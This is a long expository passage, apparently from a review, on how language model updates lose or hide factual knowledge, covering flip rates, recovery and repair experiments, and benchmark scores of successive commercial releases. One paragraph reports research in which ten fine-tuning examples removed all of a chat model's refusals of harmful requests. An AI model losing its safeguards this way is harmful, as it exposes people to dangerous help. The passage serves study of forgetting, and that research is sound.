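A user who moves to a new release usually gets several of these changes at once, sometimes with a new base model too. *MUSCLE*, an early study of such updates in language models by researchers mostly at Apple, trained small add-ons called adapters for the same task on an old and a new base model, then counted the questions that flipped from right to wrong. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions flipped. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, two small models from Microsoft, accuracy rose from 32% to 70% and only 2.5% of the questions flipped. Smaller overall gains generally came with more flips.

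Part of that pattern comes from measuring losses as a share of all questions. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so it had few correct answers to lose. After the update, 2.0% of all problems went from right to wrong, the lowest figure for any update on that test, but those were 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, the loss was 8.5% of all problems and 35% of the solved ones. An update that greatly improves a model can still lose many of its old correct answers.

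*MUSCLE* also offers a remedy, which is to train the new adapter further on the task's data. Wherever the adapter predicted the wrong next token, this training pulled it towards the old model's probabilities, and everywhere else towards the new model's. For the Llama update, this cut the flips on HellaSwag by 41% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It did little where the new model was already much better than the old one. A developer would also need training examples from the affected field, so the method is hard to use if nobody has noticed that the field is at risk.

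*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared finished assistants instead. It covered six updates of models with 7 to 9 billion weights on six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one example, a question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

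The table covers five of the updates. Sheng and Lu treat the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Sheng and Lu did not correct for guessing, so the fourth column corrects their counts with Harmon and colleagues' formula, assuming ten options for every MMLU-Pro question.

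| Update | Change in MMLU-Pro accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate, MMLU-Pro | Same, corrected for guessing | Negative flip rate, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | 24% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | 17% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | 11% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | 19% | 44.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | 13% | 47.2% |

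The corrected MMLU-Pro rates are similar to those that Harmon and colleagues found for single training steps in models of this size. The GPQA rates mean very little, although they look worse, because the old models got only 28–33% of those questions right and guessing alone would give 25%. For all five updates, the formula predicts more chance flips than occurred (76 versus 38 for Mistral), so the corrected rate is zero. This is probably because successive versions often make the same guess, so the correction may be too strong for MMLU-Pro as well.

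### Sending risky questions back to the old model

If a service could tell which answers an update had probably made worse, it could send those questions to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that a program can compute while the models are answering.

On multiple-choice questions, the best simple sign of a flip was low confidence in the new model, meaning that it gave a low probability to its chosen option. Each sign's score is how often it ranks a random flipped question as riskier than a random question that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence in the new model scored 0.82–0.85. Low confidence in the old model scored 0.74–0.84, so most of the lost answers were ones the old model had guessed or given with low confidence.

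In practice, though, nobody knows in advance which questions the old model would get right. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59–0.63, because it is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. The difference between the two versions' probabilities for the answer options scored higher, at 0.67–0.77. But calculating it requires running both models on every question, and a large difference does not show which one is right.

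For mathematics and code, the better signs often measured how much the two versions differed on the wording of a whole answer. No single sign was best for every task or update.

Sheng and Lu then simulated the fallback, with a budget of 10% of the questions to send back to the old version. Sending a question back helps when only the old version answers it correctly, and hurts when only the new version does. If the new version is better overall, the second case is more common, so choosing questions at random lowers accuracy.

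Sheng and Lu tried three combinations of update and test. For Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the new model's confidence caught 40% of the negative flips, while a measure of disagreement between the versions caught 27% and slightly lowered overall accuracy. For Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 on a programming test, a disagreement measure caught 31% and accuracy stayed the same. The only clear net gain was 1.8 points, for Gemma on another programming test. That test has 164 problems, so the gain amounts to about three of them. Sheng and Lu also chose these warning signs after seeing the results.

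They did not try the fallback on knowledge questions, where it could help more. Of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Llama 3.1 missed 277 that the old version had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 259 that the old version had missed. A service that always picked the right version would have scored 9 points higher than Llama 3.1 alone, but the signs found so far of which version is right are much too weak for that. If a developer knows that the new version has lost knowledge of a particular niche, sending every question on that subject to the old version may work better than judging each answer, as long as the old version is still running.

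### Why the losses look milder than in forgetting experiments

Harmon and colleagues list earlier studies of forgetting in language models, most of which report heavy losses. One found a drop of about 10 points on MMLU after fine-tuning on a series of tasks. Harmon and colleagues mostly found much smaller losses in their own work.

The main reason is probably the training data. Experiments on continual learning, the study of how networks learn one thing after another, typically train a model on a sequence of narrow tasks, often without any earlier material mixed in. Developers of general assistants use a broad mixture, which works partly like replaying earlier material. The models that Harmon and colleagues tested after narrow training, such as OpenMath2, did show heavy losses, so the two sets of results don't really conflict.

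Selection must also partly explain why released models show little forgetting on general tests such as MMLU. Developers check these tests during training and are unlikely to release a version that does badly on them. They don't make similar checks for niche knowledge, such as facts about lighthouse keepers.

The tests can also miss lost knowledge. Exam questions mostly concern facts that appear in many documents, which a model retains better than facts with four source pages. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, and in Davidson and colleagues' experiments, recognition outlasted recall. A model that can no longer name the keeper of Hallin Point might well pick "Joseph Marrack" from a list of four, and the test would record no loss. This may partly explain why Olmo 3 beat OLMo 2 on MMLU but did worse on PopQA.

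Random variation has the opposite effect and makes losses look larger. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly both before and after an update. If a tester samples one answer from each version, 24% of such questions will go from right to wrong although nothing has changed. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always taking the most probable answer, but then a tiny shift between two nearly equal options counts as a full flip. They cite Cacioli's argument that repeated sampling measures change more reliably. The choice of method matters most for facts that a model gets right only some of the time, which include many long-tail facts.

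## Recovery experiments: is a forgotten fact erased or only out of reach?

A negative flip shows that the new version answers wrongly, but not whether the fact is still in its weights. If it is, a different prompt, longer reasoning or a little more training may bring it back without the model seeing the fact again. If training has erased it, the model can only relearn it from text that states it.

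### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had more trouble recalling facts, especially rare ones, than storing them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

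Models also had trouble with reversed questions, which ask for whatever the source text mentions first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, nine of the 13 models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions, so the models had stored the connection but could not always produce the name. A user would therefore get some of the facts that a model fails to recall by asking in the other direction.

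Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those that were not encoded. This gap suggests that reasoning does not mainly produce good guesses, which should help both groups more evenly. The models also became more consistent over repeated attempts, which rules out the explanation that reasoning just varies the answers until one happens to be right. Recall improved most for rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose by 20.1 points on the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points on the most-viewed. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

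A company can therefore make facts disappear and come back without touching the weights, by changing how long a model reasons before it answers.

The 13 models include several from the same developers, but they allow only a rough comparison between versions. Over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures of recall, and the proportion was higher for stronger models. So when GPT-5.2 misses a fact from Wikipedia, the fact is more likely out of reach than absent. These overall rates don't show how many facts GPT-5 recalled and GPT-5.2 did not. Someone would have to identify those facts and check whether GPT-5.2 still encodes them.

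In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. If a company replaces a large model with a small one, many of the facts that the new model can't recall will be absent from its weights, not just out of reach.

### When the model infers the wrong task

A prompt tells a model what to write about, but the model also has to infer what kind of text should come next. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan attribute some apparent forgetting to this step. One way to write the idea is

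$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $t$ the task that the model takes the prompt to set. Fine-tuning on one kind of task can raise the probability $p(t\mid x)$ of that task for prompts that have nothing to do with it. The model's answers then get worse even if $p(y\mid x,t)$, what it would write if it had the right task in mind, has not changed. A code model that replies to a question about the US president with a program is a plain case of this.

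If that is what happened, rewording the prompt may be enough to undo the loss. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha and colleagues' work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. This explanation fits skills and answer formats best, and fits less well when a model is clearly doing the right task, such as naming a lighthouse keeper, but gives the wrong name.

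*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic example. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat model refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes of training on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant, it refused none. Ten passes on ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The team also trained a Llama 3 model on eight tasks in turn, and accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and rebounded while the model was learning a later one.

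Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. But the safety example is weak evidence about facts. Ten examples could not teach a model thousands of forgotten birth dates, but they may be enough to teach it to refuse again from scratch, because refusing is a single simple behaviour.

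### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Researchers have long treated quick relearning as the standard sign that a memory has survived. Palit and colleagues cite a series of studies from 1987 to 1998 in which small networks quickly relearned forgotten associations, and training on unrelated associations could even restore the forgotten ones. But if the retraining data includes the lost facts, a high score afterwards is weak evidence that they survived, because the model may have learned them anew. The speed of relearning is informative only when compared with a baseline, ideally how fast the model learns facts of the same kind that it never knew.

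Zheng and colleagues used a cleaner control. They retrained a model on some of the facts it had lost and tested it only on the others. They had first pretrained the model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose slowly to about 20%.

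The team then took copies of the model from many points in this training, gave each copy one pass through the questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The details were random, so learning one person's university could not help the model work out another's. Accuracy on the other half was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 updates and 96% for those from the end. Almost everything the model seemed to have forgotten was still in its weights. The recovery test was also stricter than the ordinary test, since it required the whole answer to be right rather than only the first token.

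Real facts are less random than these, so the control needs a baseline. Retraining on the keepers of some lighthouses could teach a model which surnames are common on that coast, and it would then guess a few others correctly. A developer can measure this by giving the same retraining to a comparable model that never saw the source pages. If $a$ is the retrained model's accuracy on the untouched facts and $b$ is the comparison model's, then a rough estimate of the share still stored is

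$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

Suppose a new version has lost 200 facts about lighthouses. After retraining on 100 of them, it answers 45 of the other 100 correctly, while the comparison model answers 5. The estimated share of facts still stored is $0.40/0.95$, or about 42%. The true share may be higher, because retraining can itself do some damage and may not restore access to every stored fact. The method works only for groups of facts, so it can't show whether a particular model still stores a particular keeper's name, although a correct answer from that model would make it likely.

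Zheng and colleagues tested recovery under favourable conditions. Their model had learned the biographies thoroughly, and they fine-tuned it with a learning rate 200 times smaller than in pretraining. A model learns a name that appears on only four web pages much less thoroughly.

### Forgetting that reverses during training

Palit and colleagues found a case where the training that hides old facts also brings them back. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, the first group's answers came from one half of the possible values and the second group's came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

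Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. As the model learned about them, recall of the first group partly returned, although none of those facts appeared in the training. It then declined again, slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without first collapsing.

The matrix model of memory used earlier for similar names helps to explain this. There, learning a new fact changes the scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their subject vectors. Palit and colleagues split each vector into a part $\mu$ that all subjects share and a part $e_i$ of its own:

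$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

In a space with many dimensions the individual parts barely overlap, so a new subject $j$ and an old subject $h$ overlap by about $\alpha$ plus a small random amount $\varepsilon_{jh}$. Let $g_j(y)$ be how strongly one training step on new fact $j$ pushes up answer $y$. In the matrix model, a pass through all the new facts changes the old fact's score for that answer by

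$$\eta\,\alpha\sum_j g_j(y)\;+\;\eta\sum_j \varepsilon_{jh}\,g_j(y).$$

The first sum is the same for every old fact. If the new answers are all of one kind, this sum is large and lifts them above the old answers for every old fact, but it hardly changes how the old answers rank against each other. At the low point of the collapse, the team's simplest model still ranked the right answer first among the old answers for most old facts. If the new answers are as varied as the old ones, the pushes mostly cancel. This may be why learning a million random identifiers did so little harm in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where the new answers were countries, like the old ones. The second sum differs from fact to fact, builds up slowly, and causes the lasting losses.

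The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length. When the shared shift grows, the part of each vector that identifies a particular fact has to shrink. To leading order, the size $s$ of the shift changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=K\left(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{own}}\right),\qquad K>0.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the individual part of the new facts' vectors. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how far the shared direction and the individual parts favour the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. At first the shared direction helps and the individual parts favour wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned each new person individually, $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is positive and the shared direction gives no further help.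 The shift now interferes with recall of the new facts as well as the old ones, so training shrinks it, and the old facts become accessible again.

To check this in the small transformer, the team subtracted the average change in answer scores from the scores for every old fact. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

They also tested a real language model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, and tracked 422 facts it already knew. Fine-tuning on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages produced the same collapse, recovery and slow decline. With four times as many people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer. But when the new facts were about which companies make real products, the old facts never came back by themselves. A product's name gives some indication of the kind of company that makes it, so the shared direction stays useful and training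 doesn't undo the shift.

Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each acting along a single direction. When Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the change from every matrix, the model recalled most of the facts that training had not brought back. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. One direction per matrix can hold little of the detail of hundreds of separate facts, so most of the information the model needed to answer must have survived in the rest of the weights.

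The point at which a developer stops a training run can therefore determine which facts a version seems to have lost. It is unclear how strong this effect is in commercial models. Palit and colleagues tested one small pretrained model and expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data. Broad training mixtures also contain answers of every kind, which should cancel most of the shared push. The effect is more likely to appear during a long run of narrow post-training.

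### Two ways to repair a fine-tuned model

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a model using only its weights from before and after fine-tuning, without any training data. They break the change in each weight matrix into components with strengths $s_i$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_i$, then keep only the strong ones:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{old}}+\sum_{s_i>\tau}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

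For a square matrix, the threshold $\tau$ is about 2.86 times the median strength. It comes from random matrix theory, which predicts how strong the components of pure noise would be. In one matrix that Abro and Tahir examined, 30 of 3,072 components exceeded the threshold. They regard these as the new skill and the rest as by-products of training that damage other abilities.

Researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on seven tasks each and ran nine other tests before and after. Of the 126 resulting scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. On average, the repair recovered 81% of the losses and kept 73% of the incidental gains and 97% of the accuracy on the fine-tuned task.

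One of the abilities tested was factual recall, using quiz questions from TriviaQA. The original Qwen model answered 47.7% of them correctly without any documents to consult. The table shows the four cases in which fine-tuning lowered that score. The last column gives the result of averaging the old and new weights.

| Fine-tuning task | After fine-tuning | After spectral repair | After averaging |
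|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 36.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Choosing passages that answer a question | 35.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 30.1% | 50.5% | 49.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 30.0% | 47.6% | 49.3% |

The recovery is complete, but plain averaging works equally well, so the spectral method has no clear advantage for this purpose. Both methods partly restore the old weights. In the pronoun case, the change after repair was only about a third as large as the original one. The results therefore show that a developer who has kept the old weights can restore the answers, but not that the fine-tuned weights alone still held them.

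TriviaQA scores also seem to depend on more than knowledge. The Llama model's score rose from 33.6% to between 45% and 54% after every one of the seven fine-tunings, including one on pronouns, which doesn't teach trivia answers. Only exact matches count as correct, so a model that learns to answer briefly will score higher. Qwen's losses may be partly due to changes in how it answers rather than lost knowledge.

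In a fifth Qwen case, with logic puzzles, the model scored about 47% both before and after fine-tuning, but 29% after the repair. Since both the original and the fine-tuned weights could produce the answers, the repair more likely blocked access to the facts or changed the form of the answers than removed the knowledge.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small second network, about 0.13% of the model's size. It reads the model's internal vectors and adds a correction just before the output:

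$$h_{\text{repaired}}=h+\lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}.$$

The factor $\lambda(x)$ depends on the prompt. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for questions in the field the model was fine-tuned for, where the model's behavior should not change. To avoid training a new side network for every model, the team trained a generator that produces the side network. Its input is a record of how the fine-tuned model's internal vectors differ from the base model's on 150 general prompts.

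On models from fields that the generator had not seen, the repair brought the average score over 15 general tests to 93.4% of the base models' average and kept 99.5% of the specialised performance. Twelve of the tests are multiple-choice or similar and the other three cover mathematics and programming, so none tests whether a model can recall a fact without being given options.

MMLU is the closest of the benchmarks to a knowledge test, and recovery there was much weaker than the average. Fine-tuning had cut the Llama 3.1 model's score from 64.0% to between 23.5% and 33.2%, depending on the fine-tuning field, and the repair raised it to between 28.1% and 38.5%. Random guessing would score 25%. Training on a few thousand contract clauses or voice commands is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of school subjects, so the model had probably lost the ability to use the question format,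 and the repair did not restore it.

On some other tests, the repaired models did better than the original. One Qwen2.5 model scored 70.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 51.4% for its base model. Tang and colleagues had trained the side networks on labelled examples from the same kinds of test, so part of the apparent recovery must be new learning. Testing on held-out questions doesn't remove this problem, because practice improves general skills that also help with new questions, even though it can't teach the model unrelated facts.

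### The evidence for real erasure

The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments is the best evidence that training erases facts. Each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts most like it, and the drift adds up. Subtracting the shared shift helped less as training went on. It hardly helped at all for the second group of people, whose answers came from the same half as the new ones, so the model had really lost the facts about them. A base model refreshed with thousands of pages about other lighthouses is in a similar position, because the new answers are also keepers' names.

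Limited capacity, which is tightest in small models, points the same way.

Recovery also tends to be incomplete. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 4% of the answers did not return. That loss is small, but it came from a single round of fine-tuning under gentle conditions. If each of five updates erased 4% of the remaining facts, about 18% would be gone. Weakly held facts would probably be lost first.

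However, a failed recovery does not prove that the fact was erased. Researchers may not have tried the right prompt or retraining, and it is hard to see how any test could rule out a trace too faint to detect. For practical purposes, a fact is gone when the model needs as many exposures to relearn it as to learn a comparable new one. None of these studies made that comparison for long-tail facts in a large commercial model.

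### When the next version has a new base model

All these experiments follow one set of weights through further training. A base model trained from scratch doesn't start from its predecessor's weights, so it has no old traces to recover. The repair methods don't apply either, because they need a model and its direct ancestor. If two models were trained independently, the difference between their weights doesn't show what the second one forgot.

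Calderon and colleagues' encoding test still works on such a model, but here it shows whether the model learned the name from its own training text. If the new model completes the local-history page with "Joseph Marrack", it did, and better post-training or longer reasoning may help it recall the name. If it can't, and retraining on other lighthouse facts doesn't help, the developer has few options besides adding the page to the training data or letting the model look it up.

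## Scores of successive commercial releases on tests of factual knowledge

Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can't retrain or repair a model to find out what it still stores. But outsiders can ask every new release the same questions and compare the scores.

### Three tests of obscure facts

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should never change. One hired trainer wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions where their answers matched. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. A language model grades each of the tested model's answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

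*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports further problems with SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected wrong answers, leaving 1,000 questions, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. Models that can search the web score almost perfectly, so the test measures parametric knowledge only if the tester turns search off.

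The largest of the three tests, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. One question is which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them, which may favour OpenAI's models. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information from 2025, so a newer model gains little just from having more recent training text.

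Artificial Analysis replaced this test in October 2026 with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

These tests are better at showing progress than at showing losses. A new version can lose only facts that the old one knew, and the test makers removed many of those. For most SimpleQA questions, OpenAI required that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. For the verified set, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all missed. Selecting questions this way puts those models at a disadvantage against their successors. GPT-4o scores 3.5 points lower on the verified set than on the original, while o4-mini, which wasn't used in the selection, scores 2.9 points higher.

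Training on the test questions can also distort the comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, warns on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had probably seen the questions in training.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Suppose a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and $i$ incorrectly, and either declines the rest or gets them only partly right. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

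$$A=\frac{c}{n},\qquad H=\frac{i}{n-c},\qquad \text{net score}=100\,\frac{c-i}{n}=100\,\big[A-H(1-A)\big].$$

$A$ is accuracy. $H$ is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing when the model declines to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, the highest recorded at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. The model gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. It refused to answer the remaining 6% or got them partly right, and its net score was $57-37=20$.

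None of the three figures is enough by itself. A model can raise its accuracy by guessing and lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The net score reflects both knowledge and caution. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

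A net score can rise without any gain in knowledge, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 24 April 2026, Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26, compared with 14 for Opus 4.6 in March. That score and its hallucination rate of 36% imply an accuracy of about 46%. Opus 4.6 had also scored 46%, so the net score rose because the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers.

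Scores also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Artificial Analysis tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions with no added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has added a line that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a best guess. The average refusal rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also retired the old scores, because a score doesn't measure how much a model knows if the model declines four in five questions.

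### Versions in order

The table shows accuracy on the first version of AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard on 4 March 2026. A down arrow marks a model that scored lower than the previous version, and an up arrow marks the first later version to regain the score from before the fall.

| Product line | Correct answers in per cent, oldest version first |
|---|---|
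| OpenAI, little or no reasoning | GPT-4o (August 2024) 23.7, GPT-4o (November 2024) 19.7 ↓, GPT-4.1 24.2 ↑, GPT-5 28.1, GPT-5.1 29.1, GPT-5.2 29.3 |
| OpenAI, reasoning | o1 34.7, o3 38.4, GPT-5 40.7, GPT-5.1 37.6 ↓, GPT-5.2 43.8 ↑ |
| Claude Sonnet, no reasoning | 3.7 28.3, 4 22.4 ↓, 4.5 27.5, 4.6 38.0 ↑ |
| Claude Haiku, no reasoning | 3 17.2, 3.5 13.0 ↓, 4.5 13.7 |
| Claude Opus, reasoning | 4.5 45.7, 4.6 46.4 |
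| Gemini Pro, reasoning | 2.5 39.0, 3 55.9, 3.1 55.3 ↓ |
| Gemini Flash, no reasoning | 2.0 23.6, 2.5 26.5, 2.5 (September 2025) 26.7, 3 45.5 |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | V3 25.4, V3-0324 22.2 ↓, V3.1 23.1, V3.1 Terminus 23.5, V3.2 Exp 22.7 ↓, V3.2 24.2 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | R1 30.7, R1-0528 31.0, V3.1 28.8 ↓, V3.1 Terminus 27.9 ↓, V3.2 Exp 28.3, V3.2 33.5 ↑ |
| Kimi, no reasoning | K2 26.8, K2-0905 25.4 ↓, K2.5 22.9 ↓ |
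| GLM, reasoning | 4.6 27.3, 4.7 29.3, 5 26.9 ↓ |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 3.1 19.4, 3.3 17.9 ↓ |

(Moonshot makes Kimi, Z AI makes GLM and Meta makes Llama.)

Some of the drops are too small to mean much. With a different set of 6,000 similar questions, two equally knowledgeable versions could easily have differed by about 1.5 points. This margin is cautious because all the versions answered the same questions. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is well within it.

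The main trend in accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* is steeply upward. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. On the March leaderboard, both score 41% and Gemini 3 Pro leads with 56%. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% on the leaderboard of 5 September. On version 1.1 of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 is 79% accurate and has a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

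As with the open models, a total can rise even when the new release misses questions that the old one got right. Going by the totals alone, Gemini 3 Pro could have missed all 2,340 questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. Artificial Analysis has published only 600 of its questions, to keep the rest out of training data. However, Epoch AI publishes logs with each model's answer to every SimpleQA Verified question, so anyone could count the negative flips between two releases.

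How long a model reasons often affects its score more than its version does. GPT-5.2 scored 29.3% without reasoning, 37.7% at medium effort and 43.8% at the highest setting. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. The recovery from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is therefore doubtful, because Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than any the table lists for GPT-5.1. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 scored 1.1 points below GPT-5, and without reasoning the three versions scored nearly the same.

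### How much of a fall is abstention?

A version that has learned to say "I don't know" will lose some correct answers even if it has kept every fact. The published figures make it possible to check whether this could account for a whole fall. The share of questions that a model left unanswered or answered only partly is

$$U=(1-A)(1-H).$$

Suppose the new version knows exactly what the old one knew and simply declines more often. All its missing correct answers must then be among the extra questions it declined, and the share of those that the old version had right must be

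$$q=\frac{A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}}{U_{\text{new}}-U_{\text{old}}}.$$

A model should decline the questions it is least likely to answer correctly, so $q$ should be lower than the old version's success rate on all the questions it answered, which is $A_{\text{old}}/(1-U_{\text{old}})$. If $q$ is higher, the new version must be declining questions it was especially likely to get right.

These are the results for the larger falls, and for Llama:

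| Update | Accuracy | Unanswered or partly right | $q$ | Old version's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 29.3 to 26.9% | 7 to 48% | 6% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku | 17.2 to 13.0% | 18 to 51% | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, reasoning | 40.7 to 37.6% | 11 to 30% | 16% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | 26.8 to 22.9% | 19 to 40% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, August to November 2024 | 23.7 to 19.7% | 31 to 50% | 21% | 34% |
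| DeepSeek V3 to V3-0324 | 25.4 to 22.2% | 8 to 18% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4 | 28.3 to 22.4% | 34 to 46% | 50% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 to V3.1, reasoning | 31.0 to 28.8% | 11 to 14% | 72% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.2 Exp | 25.4 to 22.7% | 8 to 8% | none possible | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3, 70 billion weights | 19.4 to 17.9% | 20 to 12% | none possible | 24% |

Abstention is enough to explain the drop in accuracy for the first five updates. GLM-5 is the clearest example, since its accuracy fell by only 2.4 points even though it left almost half the questions without a full answer. The November GPT-4o is similar. A smaller model would also have scored lower, but the drop can be explained without assuming one. GPT-4.1 then brought the score back up and left only 15% of the questions without a full answer, so much of that recovery may have come from answering more often.

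The calculation can't prove that these five models kept all their knowledge, since a developer may make a model more cautious in the same update that damages its memory. Testing both versions with Epoch AI's guessing prompt would provide more evidence.

The same check works on SimpleQA Verified, where Haas and colleagues report an accuracy of 23.0% for o4-mini and 17.3% for the later GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini attempted 40% of the questions and o4-mini 97%. If GPT-5 mini had attempted as many questions as o4-mini and answered a tenth of the additional ones correctly, the two would have tied. On AA-Omniscience, with both models at high effort, the gap is less than a point.

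Claude Sonnet 4's score is harder to explain. If it scored lower only because it declined more questions, Sonnet 3.7 would have to have answered half of those extra questions correctly. With reasoning switched on, this share, $q$, is again about 50%, the same as the older model's success rate. So either Sonnet 4 declined questions with little regard to whether it knew the answers, or it had also lost some facts or some ability to recall them. Sonnet 4.5 again answered about as often as Sonnet 3.7, and its accuracy was within a point of the older model's.

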